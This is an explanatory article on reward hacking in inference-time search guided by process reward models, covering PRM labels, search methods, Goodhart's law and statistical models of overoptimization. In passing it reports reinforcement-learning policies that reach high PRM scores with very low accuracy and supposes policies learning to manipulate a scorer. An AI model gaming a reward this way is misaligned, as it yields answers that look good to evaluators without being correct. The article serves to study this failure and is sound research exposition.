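# Reward hacking in inference-time search guided by process reward models

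## Searching for a solution with a process reward model

A large language model solves a mathematics problem by writing out its reasoning and then an answer. It picks each word partly at random, so repeated attempts at the same problem produce different texts and often different answers. Inference-time search makes use of this variation. The model writes many full or partial attempts, a second model scores them, and the search keeps those with high scores. Neither model changes during the search, and all the extra computation goes into that one problem.

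The outcome of the search then depends on the scores. Reward hacking occurs when a procedure that maximises a score finds ways to raise it that do not serve the score's intended purpose. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a model's weights to increase a reward. Reward hacking can also occur in a search that leaves the weights unchanged. As the search considers more candidates, the best score rises, but the highest-scoring reasoning may stop improving or even get worse.

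### The policy, the prefix and the two kinds of scorer

The language model that proposes the reasoning is the policy model. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action, which here is the next reasoning step. Researchers choose what counts as a step. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran searches on competition mathematics with Google's PaLM 2. They prompted the policy to write its steps on separate lines and split the text at the line breaks. Other methods score every token or merge neighbouring steps, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025). A partial solution, called a prefix, consists of the problem and the steps written so far.

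An outcome reward model (ORM) takes the problem p and a finished solution and returns one number, usually an estimate of the chance that the final answer is right. Its training data is easy to label because a script can compare each sampled answer with the known one. A process reward model (PRM) returns a number after every step: rᵢ = R(p, s₁, …, sᵢ), where s₁ to sᵢ are the steps so far. It can therefore score partial solutions, which makes it useful for guiding the search.

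*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which the ORM and the PRM disagreed. A question from a Hungarian school-leaving exam concerns an arithmetic sequence that begins with 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. One sampled solution gives the sum of the first six terms as 90 + 15d instead of 108 + 15d, where d is the difference between consecutive terms, and ends with −8 instead of −18. The ORM gave this solution 0.84 and a solution with the right answer only 0.73. The PRM gave the incorrect sum 0.53 and the later steps shown 0.38, while every step shown from the other solution scored at least 0.85. Wang and colleagues chose the example to show their PRM at its best, so it can't be used to estimate how often a PRM catches such errors.

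### What a PRM learns to predict

A PRM is itself a language model, which its developers have fine-tuned to put out a number between 0 and 1 after each step. (Some PRMs write a critique first and derive the number from it.) In the usual set-up, training minimises the cross-entropy between the score rᵢ and a label yᵢ, summed over the steps:

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

This loss is lowest when the score equals the average label of prefixes like the current one. The meaning of a PRM score therefore depends on the meaning of the labels, and the term "step label" is used for two quite different things.

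Some PRMs are trained to estimate the chance that a step is correct. Their labels come from human annotators, who read a solution and mark each step as right or wrong. The best-known dataset, PRM800K, was released in 2023 and contains about 800,000 of these labels on solutions by OpenAI's GPT-4.

A process reward model (PRM) can instead be trained to estimate the value of a prefix, which is the probability that a specified policy, continuing from that prefix, reaches a correct answer. Wang and colleagues label steps for value without human annotation. They cut a solution after step i and have a language model (the "completer") write N continuations, called Monte Carlo rollouts, that each run to a final answer. The soft label for the step is the share of continuations whose final answer matches the known one. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them does and 0 otherwise. With eight continuations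 per step, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 270,000 to MATH, a set of competition problems. Snell and colleagues used sixteen continuations per step, written by the policy model itself, and trained on soft labels, so their PRM estimates value as defined here.

*LeanPRM* (2026) notes that most labels still come from one of these two sources. It presents an alternative that takes labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

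A single prefix shows how much correctness and value can differ. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) applies the Math-Shepherd procedure to a small task in which a model is given x = 51290 and y = 90718 and must calculate 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y. The first step of the model's solution reads 3x = 153770. The correct product is 153870, so a human annotator would mark the step wrong. The rollout procedure instead cuts the text after this step and has Llama-3-8B write ten completions. Most would presumably carry the error into the sum. But if only one of the ten recalculates 3x and reaches the correct sum, and the checking script looks only at the last number, then the step's correctness label is 0, its soft label is 0.1 and its hard label is 1.

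Conversely, a prefix may be free of error and still have a low value, because it sets up an equation that the policy usually solves incorrectly, or because it makes a true remark that doesn't help solve the problem. Value also depends on the policy. A stronger model would recover from more bad prefixes and correctly complete more good ones, so the same prefix has a different value for it.

Sampling more continuations makes a hard label more likely to mark a wrong step as good. If each continuation has a chance q of rescuing the step, this happens with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For q = 0.1, that is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. The hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time at N = 4 and less often at larger N, which they attributed to false positives, whereas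 the soft labels moved closer to the human ones as N grew. The PRM still performed about equally well with either kind of label, and they chose hard labels for convenience. Even at N = 4, though, about one hard label in seven disagreed with the annotator, and a PRM learns from that noise before any search begins.

### From step scores to one answer

A PRM scores each step of a solution, so a search that chooses between finished solutions must reduce those scores to one per solution. Three rules for doing this are common.

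Wang and colleagues use the minimum step score, which treats a solution as no better than its worst step. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) interprets the product of the scores as the probability that the whole solution is free of error, which holds if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are. The product also penalizes long solutions. Ten steps scored 0.95 each have a product of 0.60, lower than the 0.64 for two steps scored 0.80 each. The remaining rule uses only the last step's score.

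The choice of aggregation rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.90, 0.40 and 0.95, and another scores 0.80 on all three steps. The last-step rule ranks the first solution higher (0.95 against 0.80), while the minimum (0.40 against 0.80) and the product (0.34 against 0.51) rank the second higher.

Snell and colleagues compared all three rules and found that using the last step's score worked best, although earlier work had favoured the minimum. They suspect that their soft value labels explain the difference, and there is good reason to agree. A value already accounts for errors that may come later, so multiplying the values of successive prefixes counts the same risk several times. No errors can follow the last step, so its score simply estimates whether the answer is right. They point out that a PRM used this way functions as an ORM.

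A second kind of combination works across solutions. Weighted voting puts all solutions with the same final answer into one group, adds up their scores and returns the answer with the largest total:

answer = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a] · R(p, Sᵢ)

Sᵢ is the i-th solution, aᵢ is its final answer, and the bracket equals 1 when that answer is a and 0 otherwise. Three solutions that share an answer and score 0.40 each beat a single solution with a different answer and a score of 0.90, because their scores add up to 1.20. If every score were 1, the formula would reduce to an ordinary majority vote, called self-consistency.

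Whether the votes help seems to depend on how good the PRM is. With 256 solutions per problem from DeepSeek-67B, Wang and colleagues got 45.4% of MATH problems right by majority vote, 47.0% by taking the top PRM score and 48.1% by weighted voting. On GSM8K, which is easier, the figures were 88.2%, 93.3% and 92.5%, so weighted voting did slightly worse than the PRM alone.

### Four ways to search

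The search budget is the amount of computation used on one problem. Snell and colleagues measure it in generations, where one generation is one full solution from the policy model. This measure leaves out the computation needed to run the PRM, which is not negligible, but it puts different methods on a common scale.

Best-of-N is the simplest method. The policy generates N complete solutions independently, the PRM scores them, and the search returns the one with the highest score. A weighted variant adds up the scores of solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total. In both cases, the PRM affects the choice among finished solutions but not what the policy generates.

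Beam search brings the PRM in after every step. In Snell and colleagues' version it has two settings, the number of candidates N and a number M that fixes how sharply the search narrows:

1. The policy writes N candidate first steps.
2. The PRM scores each resulting prefix.
3. The search keeps the N/M prefixes with the highest scores and deletes the rest.
4. The policy writes M different next steps for each survivor, which brings the number of prefixes back to N. The search then returns to the scoring in step 2.

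For example, with N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four prefixes each round and generates four continuations of each. It stops when the solutions are complete or after a maximum number of rounds, which is 40 in the experiments. A weighted vote among the N finished solutions then chooses the answer. Because the policy writes N steps per round, the whole search takes about N full generations, the same as best-of-N.

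Lookahead search differs from beam search only in how it scores candidate steps. From each candidate, the policy continues for up to k further steps, always taking the most probable next word, and the PRM's score at the end of this continuation becomes the candidate's score. The idea is that a prefix is easier to judge once one has seen where it leads. With k = 0, the method is the same as beam search. Looking ahead adds k steps per candidate, so N candidates use N × (k + 1) generations. With a budget of 256 generations and k = 3, the search can consider only 64 candidates.

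Monte Carlo tree search, which earlier found fame in programs that play Go, never deletes a prefix. It stores all of them in a tree, each with a visit count and an average score, and repeats a cycle. Starting from the bare problem, it walks down the tree, and at each fork it takes the branch with the largest value of

Q + c · √(ln n_parent / n_branch)

where Q is the branch's average score so far, the two n's are visit counts and c is a constant. The first term favours branches that have scored well, the second favours those that have had few visits. On reaching the edge of the tree, the policy writes one or more new steps. The PRM scores the new prefixes (in the classical form, a rollout to the end takes its place). The search then feeds the score into the averages of all the prefixes along the path, and the cycle starts over. When the budget runs out, the search returns the best finished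 solution or follows the branches with the most visits. The cost depends on how many steps the policy writes in each cycle, so one has to add up the generated text directly.

| Method | Text from the policy, in full solutions | When the PRM scores | Effect of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | After the solutions are complete | The solution loses the final choice |
| Beam search | About N | After every step | The search deletes the prefix for good |
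| Lookahead search | About N × (k + 1) | After every step, from k steps further on | The search deletes the prefix for good |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Varies with the number of cycles | At each new prefix | The branch gets fewer visits |

Liu and colleagues mainly distinguish methods that prune irreversibly from methods that can backtrack. Snell and colleagues give this difference less weight. They regard lookahead search as a special case of Monte Carlo tree search without the random exploration, because exploration mainly serves to learn a value function and a trained PRM already is one. This argument holds to the extent that the PRM is accurate, but when the PRM scores a good branch too low, revisiting that branch may be the only way to recover from the error.

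### A small example

This example uses the problem "A jacket costs 80 dollars. The price rises by 25% and then falls by 25%. What does the jacket cost now?" The answer is 75 dollars. Beam search runs with N = 4 and M = 2, so it keeps two of the four first steps. The scores in the example are invented.

| First step | Correct? | PRM score | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: After the rise the price is 80 × 1.25 = 100 dollars. | Yes | 0.81 | Kept |
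| B: A rise of 25% and a fall of 25% cancel out. | No | 0.88 | Kept |
| C: Together the changes multiply the price by 1.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. | Yes | 0.74 | Deleted |
| D: 25% of 80 is 25, so the price rises to 105 dollars. | No | 0.35 | Deleted |

The PRM does well on D but fails on B, a fluent, general and false sentence that it scores above both correct steps. The policy now writes two continuations for each survivor, and these happen to complete the solutions.

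| Continuation | Final answer | PRM score |
|---|---|---|
| A1: 25% of 100 is 25, so the price falls to 75 dollars. | 75 | 0.86 |
| A2: Taking the 20 dollars off again leaves 80 dollars. | 80 | 0.55 |
| B1: The jacket therefore still costs 80 dollars. | 80 | 0.90 |
| B2: 80 × 1.00 = 80 dollars. | 80 | 0.84 |

B1 ranks first by last score, by minimum score (0.88 against 0.81 for A1) and by product (0.79 against 0.70). Weighted voting on the last scores does not help, since the total is 2.29 for 80 dollars and only 0.86 for 75 dollars. The search returns 80 dollars with a high score.

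Applying best-of-4 to the same example shows how much the deletion of C mattered. Suppose the policy completes each of the four first steps once: A with A1, B with B1, C with "80 × 0.9375 = 75 dollars" at 0.87, and D with a final price of 78.75 dollars at 0.30. B1 still has the highest single score, but in a weighted vote 75 dollars gets 1.73 and 80 dollars gets 0.90, so the right answer wins despite B1's misleading score. Beam search lost the second vote for 75 dollars by deleting C after one line of reasoning, when C scored 0.14 below a false step.

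## What it means for the score to separate from correct reasoning

In the jacket problem, beam search returned a wrong answer with a score of 0.90. A single case shows only that the PRM made a mistake. Finding out whether score and correctness separate requires tracking both as the search budget grows.

### Decoupling and overoptimization

Suppose a search runs on a fixed set of problems with budget b. Let S(b) be the average PRM score of the solutions it returns, and let A(b) be its accuracy, the share of problems it answers correctly. We compare a smaller budget b₁ with a larger budget b₂.

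Decoupling occurs when the score rises and accuracy rises by less, or not at all:

S(b₂) − S(b₁) > 0 and S(b₂) − S(b₁) > A(b₂) − A(b₁)

Overoptimization is the stronger case, in which accuracy goes down:

S(b₂) > S(b₁) and A(b₂) < A(b₁)

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) uses the same pair of inequalities to test for overoptimization and requires a measure of quality independent of the score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) bases its formal definition on the threshold beyond which quality declines.

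The test for decoupling compares how much the score rises with how much accuracy rises, so both must be on the same scale. The last-step score of a value-trained PRM is on the same scale as accuracy because it estimates the probability of a right answer. If a scorer's scale is arbitrary, multiplying all its scores by ten would make the test show decoupling without changing any of the search's choices. For such a scorer, only the direction of the change in accuracy is meaningful.

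A score can also be too high without decoupling. As Wahi points out, a scorer that adds the same constant to the true quality of every output still ranks the outputs perfectly. It overstates quality by the same amount at every budget, and using it to guide the search does no harm.

### How a search can hack a reward when nothing learns

Selection alone can cause reward hacking in inference-time search, even though the policy learns nothing during the search. Wahi shows this with a small exact calculation in which a policy can produce five outputs and the scorer overrates the two rarest.

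| Output | Chance per sample | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Best-of-N returns a given output when the pool contains that output and nothing in the pool scores higher. If F is the probability that one sample scores no higher than this output, and F′ is the probability that it scores lower, then best-of-N returns the output with probability Fᴺ − F′ᴺ. Applying this formula to four budgets gives the following averages.

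| Samples N | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

With eight samples, the search most often returns c, the best output. With 64, the pool contains d or e 93% of the time, and both score higher than c. The policy's five probabilities are the same in every row.

The overrated output can be a common one. Wahi's second scorer gives its top score, 0.90, to the worthless output a, which the policy produces half the time. Best-of-4 then returns that output in 94% of cases, and average quality drops from 0.31 to 0.05 while the average score rises from 0.75 to 0.89.

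Unlike inference-time search, reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, so an output that the policy once wrote in 1 of 200 attempts can become its usual output, even on new problems. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes training as pushing the policy into the evaluator's blind spots while the two adapt to each other. In *Reward Under Attack* by Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), policies trained on PRM reward alone reached scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%.

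A search can return only what the frozen policy writes, and the policy stays the same from one problem to the next. This gives some protection against rare errors. Even with 64 samples, output e appears in only 27% of pools. It also means that a PRM's performance in training is a poor guide to its performance in search. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs often select better than ORMs at inference time but may suffer severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards can work better. The distinction between search and training is slightly less clear in practice, because if developers tune search settings to raise the PRM score, the whole system adapts to the scorer even though no weights change.

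### Four outcomes of a larger budget

A larger budget can disappoint in several ways, and only a fall in accuracy counts as overoptimization. The numbers in this table are invented.

| As the budget grows | Score | Accuracy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises more slowly than the score | 0.60 → 0.90 | 50% → 60% | Decoupling |
| Accuracy levels off | 0.60 → 0.90 | 50% → 50% | Decoupling |
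| Search falls behind independent sampling, though both improve | 0.60 → 0.70 | 50% → 60%, against 45% → 65% for sampling | Neither, on this evidence |
| Accuracy falls | 0.60 → 0.90 | 50% → 40% | Overoptimization |

When accuracy rises more slowly than the score, the extra search still helps. In Wahi's example, going from one sample to eight adds 0.48 to the score and 0.37 to the quality. When accuracy levels off, the extra computation is wasted but does no damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) similarly distinguishes optimization that becomes useless for the true goal from optimization that harms it. It proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, meaning that the measure is more often wrong by a very large amount.

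Guided search can fall behind independent sampling even while its own results improve. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) found that search lost its lead with two 7-billion-parameter policy models. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. On GSM8K, beam search with a PRM led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one finished solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. Beam search wrote eight candidates for every path it kept, so it trailed despite generating roughly eight times as much text. These results show that search came to produce right answers for fewer problems than sampling did, but not whether the answer that a PRM would finally pick got worse.

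*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) reports that on data-analysis tasks, the accuracy of beam search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 33.56% to 30.89% and then rose to 32.44% as the search budget grew. The paper links the drop to reward hacking, which is plausible, though the partial recovery doesn't fit a steady decline. All three percentages correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 450. If the researchers graded 450 answers, the initial drop amounts to twelve answers, and some of it may be chance.

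### Cases that strain the definitions

A prefix can be correct at every step and still be unlikely to reach the answer. Suppose the problem is to sum the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, and a solution begins 1 + 2 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 4 = 10. Each line is right, but a search limited to forty steps will end long before the sum is complete unless the policy changes its approach, so the prefix is correct but has low value. A high score is the right prediction for a PRM trained on step correctness, yet a search that collects such prefixes raises the score without raising accuracy. This is decoupling by the definition above, and the choice of label causes it. If the PRM was trained to estimate value, the same high score is an error.

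In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) call a prefix viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. Taken literally, this makes nearly every prefix viable, because a continuation can always discard the earlier work as mistaken and start again. Yu and colleagues use a practical version. They sample 4 continuations from the policy on GSM8K, or 16 on MATH, and call the prefix valid if any of them reaches the correct answer. From here on, "viable" has this practical sense.

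The reverse case is a right answer that rests on wrong steps, which *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* calls a false positive. In the jacket problem, a solution might claim that 25% of 80 is 25, which gives 105 dollars, and then that 25% of 105 is 30, which brings the price back to 75. This solution counts as correct when accuracy is measured. If a larger search budget replaces it with one whose steps are all correct, the score rises but accuracy stays the same, so the test indicates decoupling even though the reasoning has improved. With a PRM trained on step correctness, evaluators therefore need to check the steps before attributing a flat accuracy curve to a fault in the scorer.

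If the policy never generates a correct solution to a problem, accuracy on that problem is zero at every budget, while the best score in the pool keeps rising as the pool grows. This is decoupling by the definition, but even a perfect PRM could not return a correct answer when the policy generates none. Overoptimization cannot occur on such a problem because accuracy is already zero. A benchmark with many of these problems can therefore have a rising average score and a flat accuracy curve even if the PRM never ranks a wrong solution above a right one.

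### Coverage as the ceiling on selection

Coverage separates the limits of generation from those of selection. Best-of-N, a weighted vote and a tree search all return an answer that the policy has written, so accuracy can never exceed coverage. A selector with access to the answer key, often called an oracle, would reach that ceiling exactly. Accuracy is therefore a product:

accuracy = coverage × (share of covered problems on which the search picks a correct answer)

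If the policy solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that N independent attempts include a correct one, called coverage, is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.02, that is 73% with 64 attempts and over 99% with 256. Expected coverage never falls as N grows under independent sampling, so accuracy can fall only if selection gets worse faster than coverage improves. For example, if coverage rises from 60% to 80% while the share of covered problems where a correct attempt is selected drops from 75% to 50%, accuracy falls from 45% to 40%.

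Beam search complicates this, because PRM scores also determine which prefixes the policy continues. If the search discards every viable prefix after the second step, the finished pool contains no right answer, and the failure appears to come from generation. Yu and colleagues therefore checked, for individual rounds of selection, whether at least one valid prefix was available and whether the search kept one. They attribute most failed searches to selection. Coverage under independent sampling is also a useful reference for beam search, since no scorer has influenced it. However, it overstates how many problems the policy solves correctly, because it counts lucky guesses and false positives as solutions.

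### Goodhart's law and two of its variants

When the score separates from correct reasoning, it is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Charles Goodhart made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. Two of them, regressional and extremal, require only selecting by the measure, not intervening in the system, so they fit a search over a frozen policy.

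Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a measure equals the goal plus a random error, selecting for a high measure selects for both a high goal value and a favourable error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. In the simple model with normally distributed noise, regressional Goodhart causes decoupling without overoptimization, because the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter but falls further short of the measure. For example, if goal and error are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, a measured value of 2 corresponds to an expected goal of 1, and a measured value of 4 to an expected goal of 2.

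Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which the measure tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant mention instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds their design tolerance, so the usual relation between measured wind speed and damage no longer holds. They distinguish two causes. The learned relation may be an approximation that works only in the ordinary range, or the relation itself may change beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. For a PRM, the ordinary range is its training data. If the highest-scoring prefixes lie outside that range, nothing guarantees that correctness still rises with the score, and it may well fall.

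The causal and adversarial variants matter less here. In the causal case, a feature such as length correlates with quality only because they share a cause, so selecting for length yields longer answers that are no better. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), this should look much like the regressional case in experiments. Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the measure. The paper describes the models it studied as too weak for this and cautions that its results might not hold for stronger ones. A frozen policy cannot learn to manipulate the PRM during a search, but it could have learned to do so earlier if its training rewarded high scores from a similar model.

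### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting overoptimization in PRM-guided search rests on four premises:

1. The search selects for high scores.
2. Some wrong prefixes receive high scores.
3. A larger budget finds more of these prefixes.
4. Once the search keeps them, they take the places of correct prefixes, and later steps build on them.

A search that returns the top-scoring solution selects for high scores by construction. Weighted voting does so less clearly, because it can pass over the top-scoring solution. If accuracy fell as the search budget grew while the scores of the kept prefixes and returned solutions stayed flat, something other than selection for high scores would have to be the cause, perhaps a loss of variety among the candidates.

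It is easy to confirm that overrated wrong prefixes exist but hard to rule them out. Good results on ordinary solutions are weak evidence against them. In Wahi's example, a check on 200 ordinary samples would contain output e about once, yet best-of-512 returns it 92% of the time. It would be stronger evidence if human annotators checked the candidates produced by a large search and found that wrong prefixes almost never outscored correct ones. Replacing the PRM with an oracle would also help, because if accuracy still fell, scoring errors could not be the explanation.

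Searches with larger budgets almost certainly find more overrated prefixes, but they also find more good ones. Joo and Klabjan stress that increasing the width does both. If each candidate step has a 10% chance of being viable, 16 candidates include at least one viable step 81% of the time, and 64 candidates do so 99.9% of the time. The average number of non-viable candidates also rises, from about 14 to 58. The argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that, beyond some budget, the harm from additional errors outweighs the gain in coverage.

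In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) ran beam search with three policy models, keeping up to four prefixes from sixteen candidates. With a PRM as scorer, accuracy at the largest width was 3.4 to 8.9 points higher than with a single sample. When they instead scored text by how predictable it was under the policy, accuracy stayed flat for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. A larger search can therefore reduce accuracy, but it did not do so with this PRM at up to sixteen candidates. They did not test wider beams because a single run at width four took about a week on one GPU. Continued gains at much larger widths would count against the stronger claim.

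The premise about displacement depends on how often the policy recovers from mistakes. In Joo and Klabjan's model, losing all viable prefixes is final, whereas a real policy sometimes corrects an early mistake. A beam that keeps several prefixes also tolerates some errors, since a single overrated prefix cannot push out all the others. The natural control is best-of-N with the same policy, the same PRM and the same amount of generated text. Best-of-N deletes no unfinished solutions, so if its accuracy fell as much as beam search's, the final choice would account for the whole drop.

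## Why the highest score in a larger pool can be wrong

Best-of-N picks the candidate with the highest score, which favours candidates whose scores are too high as well as good ones. The winner's score therefore tends to overstate its quality, and the overstatement grows with the number of candidates. The winner can still be correct even if its score is too high. Whether larger pools lead to more wrong choices depends on how the scoring errors are spread across correct and wrong candidates.

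### How much the best wrong score gains from luck

Dalal and colleagues treat a candidate's score as its true quality plus random noise:

Rᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

The noise is independent for each candidate and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A pool of n candidates contains one correct candidate and n − 1 wrong ones. The wrong ones all have the same quality, which is Δ lower than the correct one's.

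The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise, which is zero on average. The wrong candidates get n − 1 draws between them, and the luckiest draw sets the score that the correct candidate has to beat. In a large pool, the expected score of the best wrong candidate exceeds its true quality by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)), where log is the natural logarithm. With σ = 1, this bonus is about 2.1 for 10 wrong candidates, 3.0 for 100 and 3.7 for 1,000. It grows slowly but without limit, so at some pool size it overtakes any fixed gap. Setting the bonus equal to Δ and solving for n gives the threshold

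n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

In this version of beam search, a beam of width k keeps k prefixes and generates k continuations of each, which makes n = k² candidates per round. The largest useful beam width is therefore the square root of n̂, rounded down.

| Gap divided by noise, Δ/σ | Threshold n̂ | Widest useful beam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |

Raising the ratio from 1 to 3 multiplies the threshold by about 34. Dalal and colleagues conclude that developers gain far more from improving the scorer than from widening the beam, and that searching beyond n̂ should make results worse.

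### Why crossing the threshold need not do harm

Beyond the threshold, the best wrong candidate scores higher on average than the correct one. Accuracy, however, depends on how often the correct candidate scores highest, compared with how often a random choice would pick it.

If Δ were zero, all n candidates would have the same distribution of scores, and the correct one would score highest with probability 1/n, the same as its chance of being picked in a random draw. Any positive gap improves its chances, so under the model's assumptions, selection by score beats a random draw at every pool size. For Δ/σ = 2, numerical integration gives the correct candidate a 71% chance of scoring highest in a pool of 8, compared with 12.5% for a random draw. In a pool of 100, about twelve times the threshold, it still scores highest 32% of the time, compared with 1% for a random draw.

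The drop from 71% to 32% comes from the model's assumption that the pool contains exactly one correct candidate, whatever its size. Growing the pool from 8 candidates to 100 therefore cuts the share of correct ones from 12.5% to 1%, as if the policy had become much worse at the problem. In a search with a frozen policy, a pool of 100 would contain about twelve correct candidates.

The conclusion reverses if the share of correct candidates stays fixed as the pool grows. Suppose that 10% of candidates are correct and that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 1 for correct candidates and 0 for wrong ones. Of the candidates that score above 2, 44% are correct. This rises to 65% above a score of 3, 83% above 4 and 93% above 5. Because the two distributions differ only in their means, each extra point of score multiplies the odds of correctness by the same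 factor, here about 2.7. Larger pools have higher maximum scores, and under these assumptions a higher score is always better evidence of correctness. This kind of noise makes the winning score too optimistic, but larger pools still improve the choice.

Dalal and colleagues call their bound conservative. Real pools often contain several correct candidates, and a beam of width k loses the correct prefix only if at least k wrong ones outscore it. For Δ/σ = 2 and 16 candidates, nearly twice the threshold, the correct candidate ranks first 59% of the time but is among the top four 89% of the time. The square-root formula also overestimates the bonus in small pools, giving 2.33 for 15 wrong candidates when the exact expected maximum of 15 standard normal draws is 1.74. With exact values, the threshold for Δ/σ = 2 rises from 8 candidates to about 28. Search should therefore help in pools of up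 to n̂ candidates, and the model gives little reason to expect harm just beyond that size.

### The beam search experiment

Dalal and colleagues ran beam searches on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used policy models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three random seeds per setting. They scored continuations with either the PRM from *Math-Shepherd* or perplexity, which ranks text higher when the policy assigns it higher probability. At width 1, the policy generates only one continuation per step, so there is nothing to select.

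| Policy model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3% | 71.1% | 71.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7% | 58.4% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4% | 42.0% | 41.0% | 38.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7% | 73.8% | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2% | 63.4% | 64.7% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3% | 50.8% | 47.9% | 51.2% |

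With the PRM, all three models did best at width 4. Mistral's accuracy dipped at width 3, but the standard error there is 3.6 points, so the dip may well be chance. The declines under perplexity are also uncertain, since the standard error is 3.4 points for Llama's 54.3% and 2.7 points for Mistral's 38.5%.

Dalal and colleagues infer from these results that the widest useful beam is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. They read both values off the accuracy curves because Δ and σ can't be observed directly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the choice of scorer matters, but it doesn't test the exponential formula. A threshold of 16 candidates would require Δ/σ of about 2.33, and nobody has checked whether this PRM reaches that ratio.

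The decline under perplexity, if it is real, is also hard to explain with equal noise. At worst, such noise makes selection no better than a random draw. For Llama to fall below its single-sample accuracy, the most predictable candidates must have been wrong more often than average, or the search must have lowered accuracy in some other way.

A case study of Mistral on high-school biology leaves open whether the scoring has a systematic fault. In 44% of 2,770 selections, the two best perplexity scores were within 0.1 of each other, and in one case a wrong candidate beat a correct one by 0.009. Near-ties like these would explain why the search gained nothing, since choosing between tied candidates is effectively random, but random choice wouldn't lower accuracy. On 25 questions answered correctly at width 1 but not at width 4, the wrong solutions consistently had the better scores. This is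 weak evidence of a systematic fault, because a search for high scores will usually return a high-scoring solution, and the researchers picked these questions because the solution was wrong.

### Wrong candidates with more widely spread errors

As the pool grows, accuracy can rise and then fall if the scorer is less reliable on some wrong candidates than on the rest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pool contains a few wrong candidates unlike the PRM's training data, and that the PRM's scores for them vary twice as much as its scores for the others.

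| Type of candidate | Share of the pool | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary wrong | 89% | 0 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar wrong | 1% | 0 | 2 |

The PRM gives unfamiliar candidates the same mean score as ordinary wrong ones, and it underrates them as often as it overrates them. But the search picks the highest-scoring candidate, so the underrated ones do not offset the overrated ones. The next table shows the proportion of each kind of candidate above a given score, and how large a pool must be to contain one candidate above that score on average.

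| Score above | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Unfamiliar wrong | Pool size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 54% | 4% | 27 |
| 3 | 55% | 29% | 16% | 240 |
| 4 | 35% | 7% | 58% | 2,600 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.4% | 95% | 15,000 |

Raising the cutoff to a score of about 3 mostly removes ordinary wrong candidates, so the share of correct ones grows. By a score of 4, almost no ordinary wrong candidates remain, and unfamiliar wrong ones outnumber correct ones. A score of 4 is 3 standard deviations above the mean for correct candidates, and 1 in 740 of them reach it, but it is only 2 standard deviations above the mean for unfamiliar wrong candidates, whose scores vary more, and 1 in 44 of them reach it. Correct candidates are ten times as common in the pool, but unfamiliar wrong ones are about 17 times as likely to score this high.

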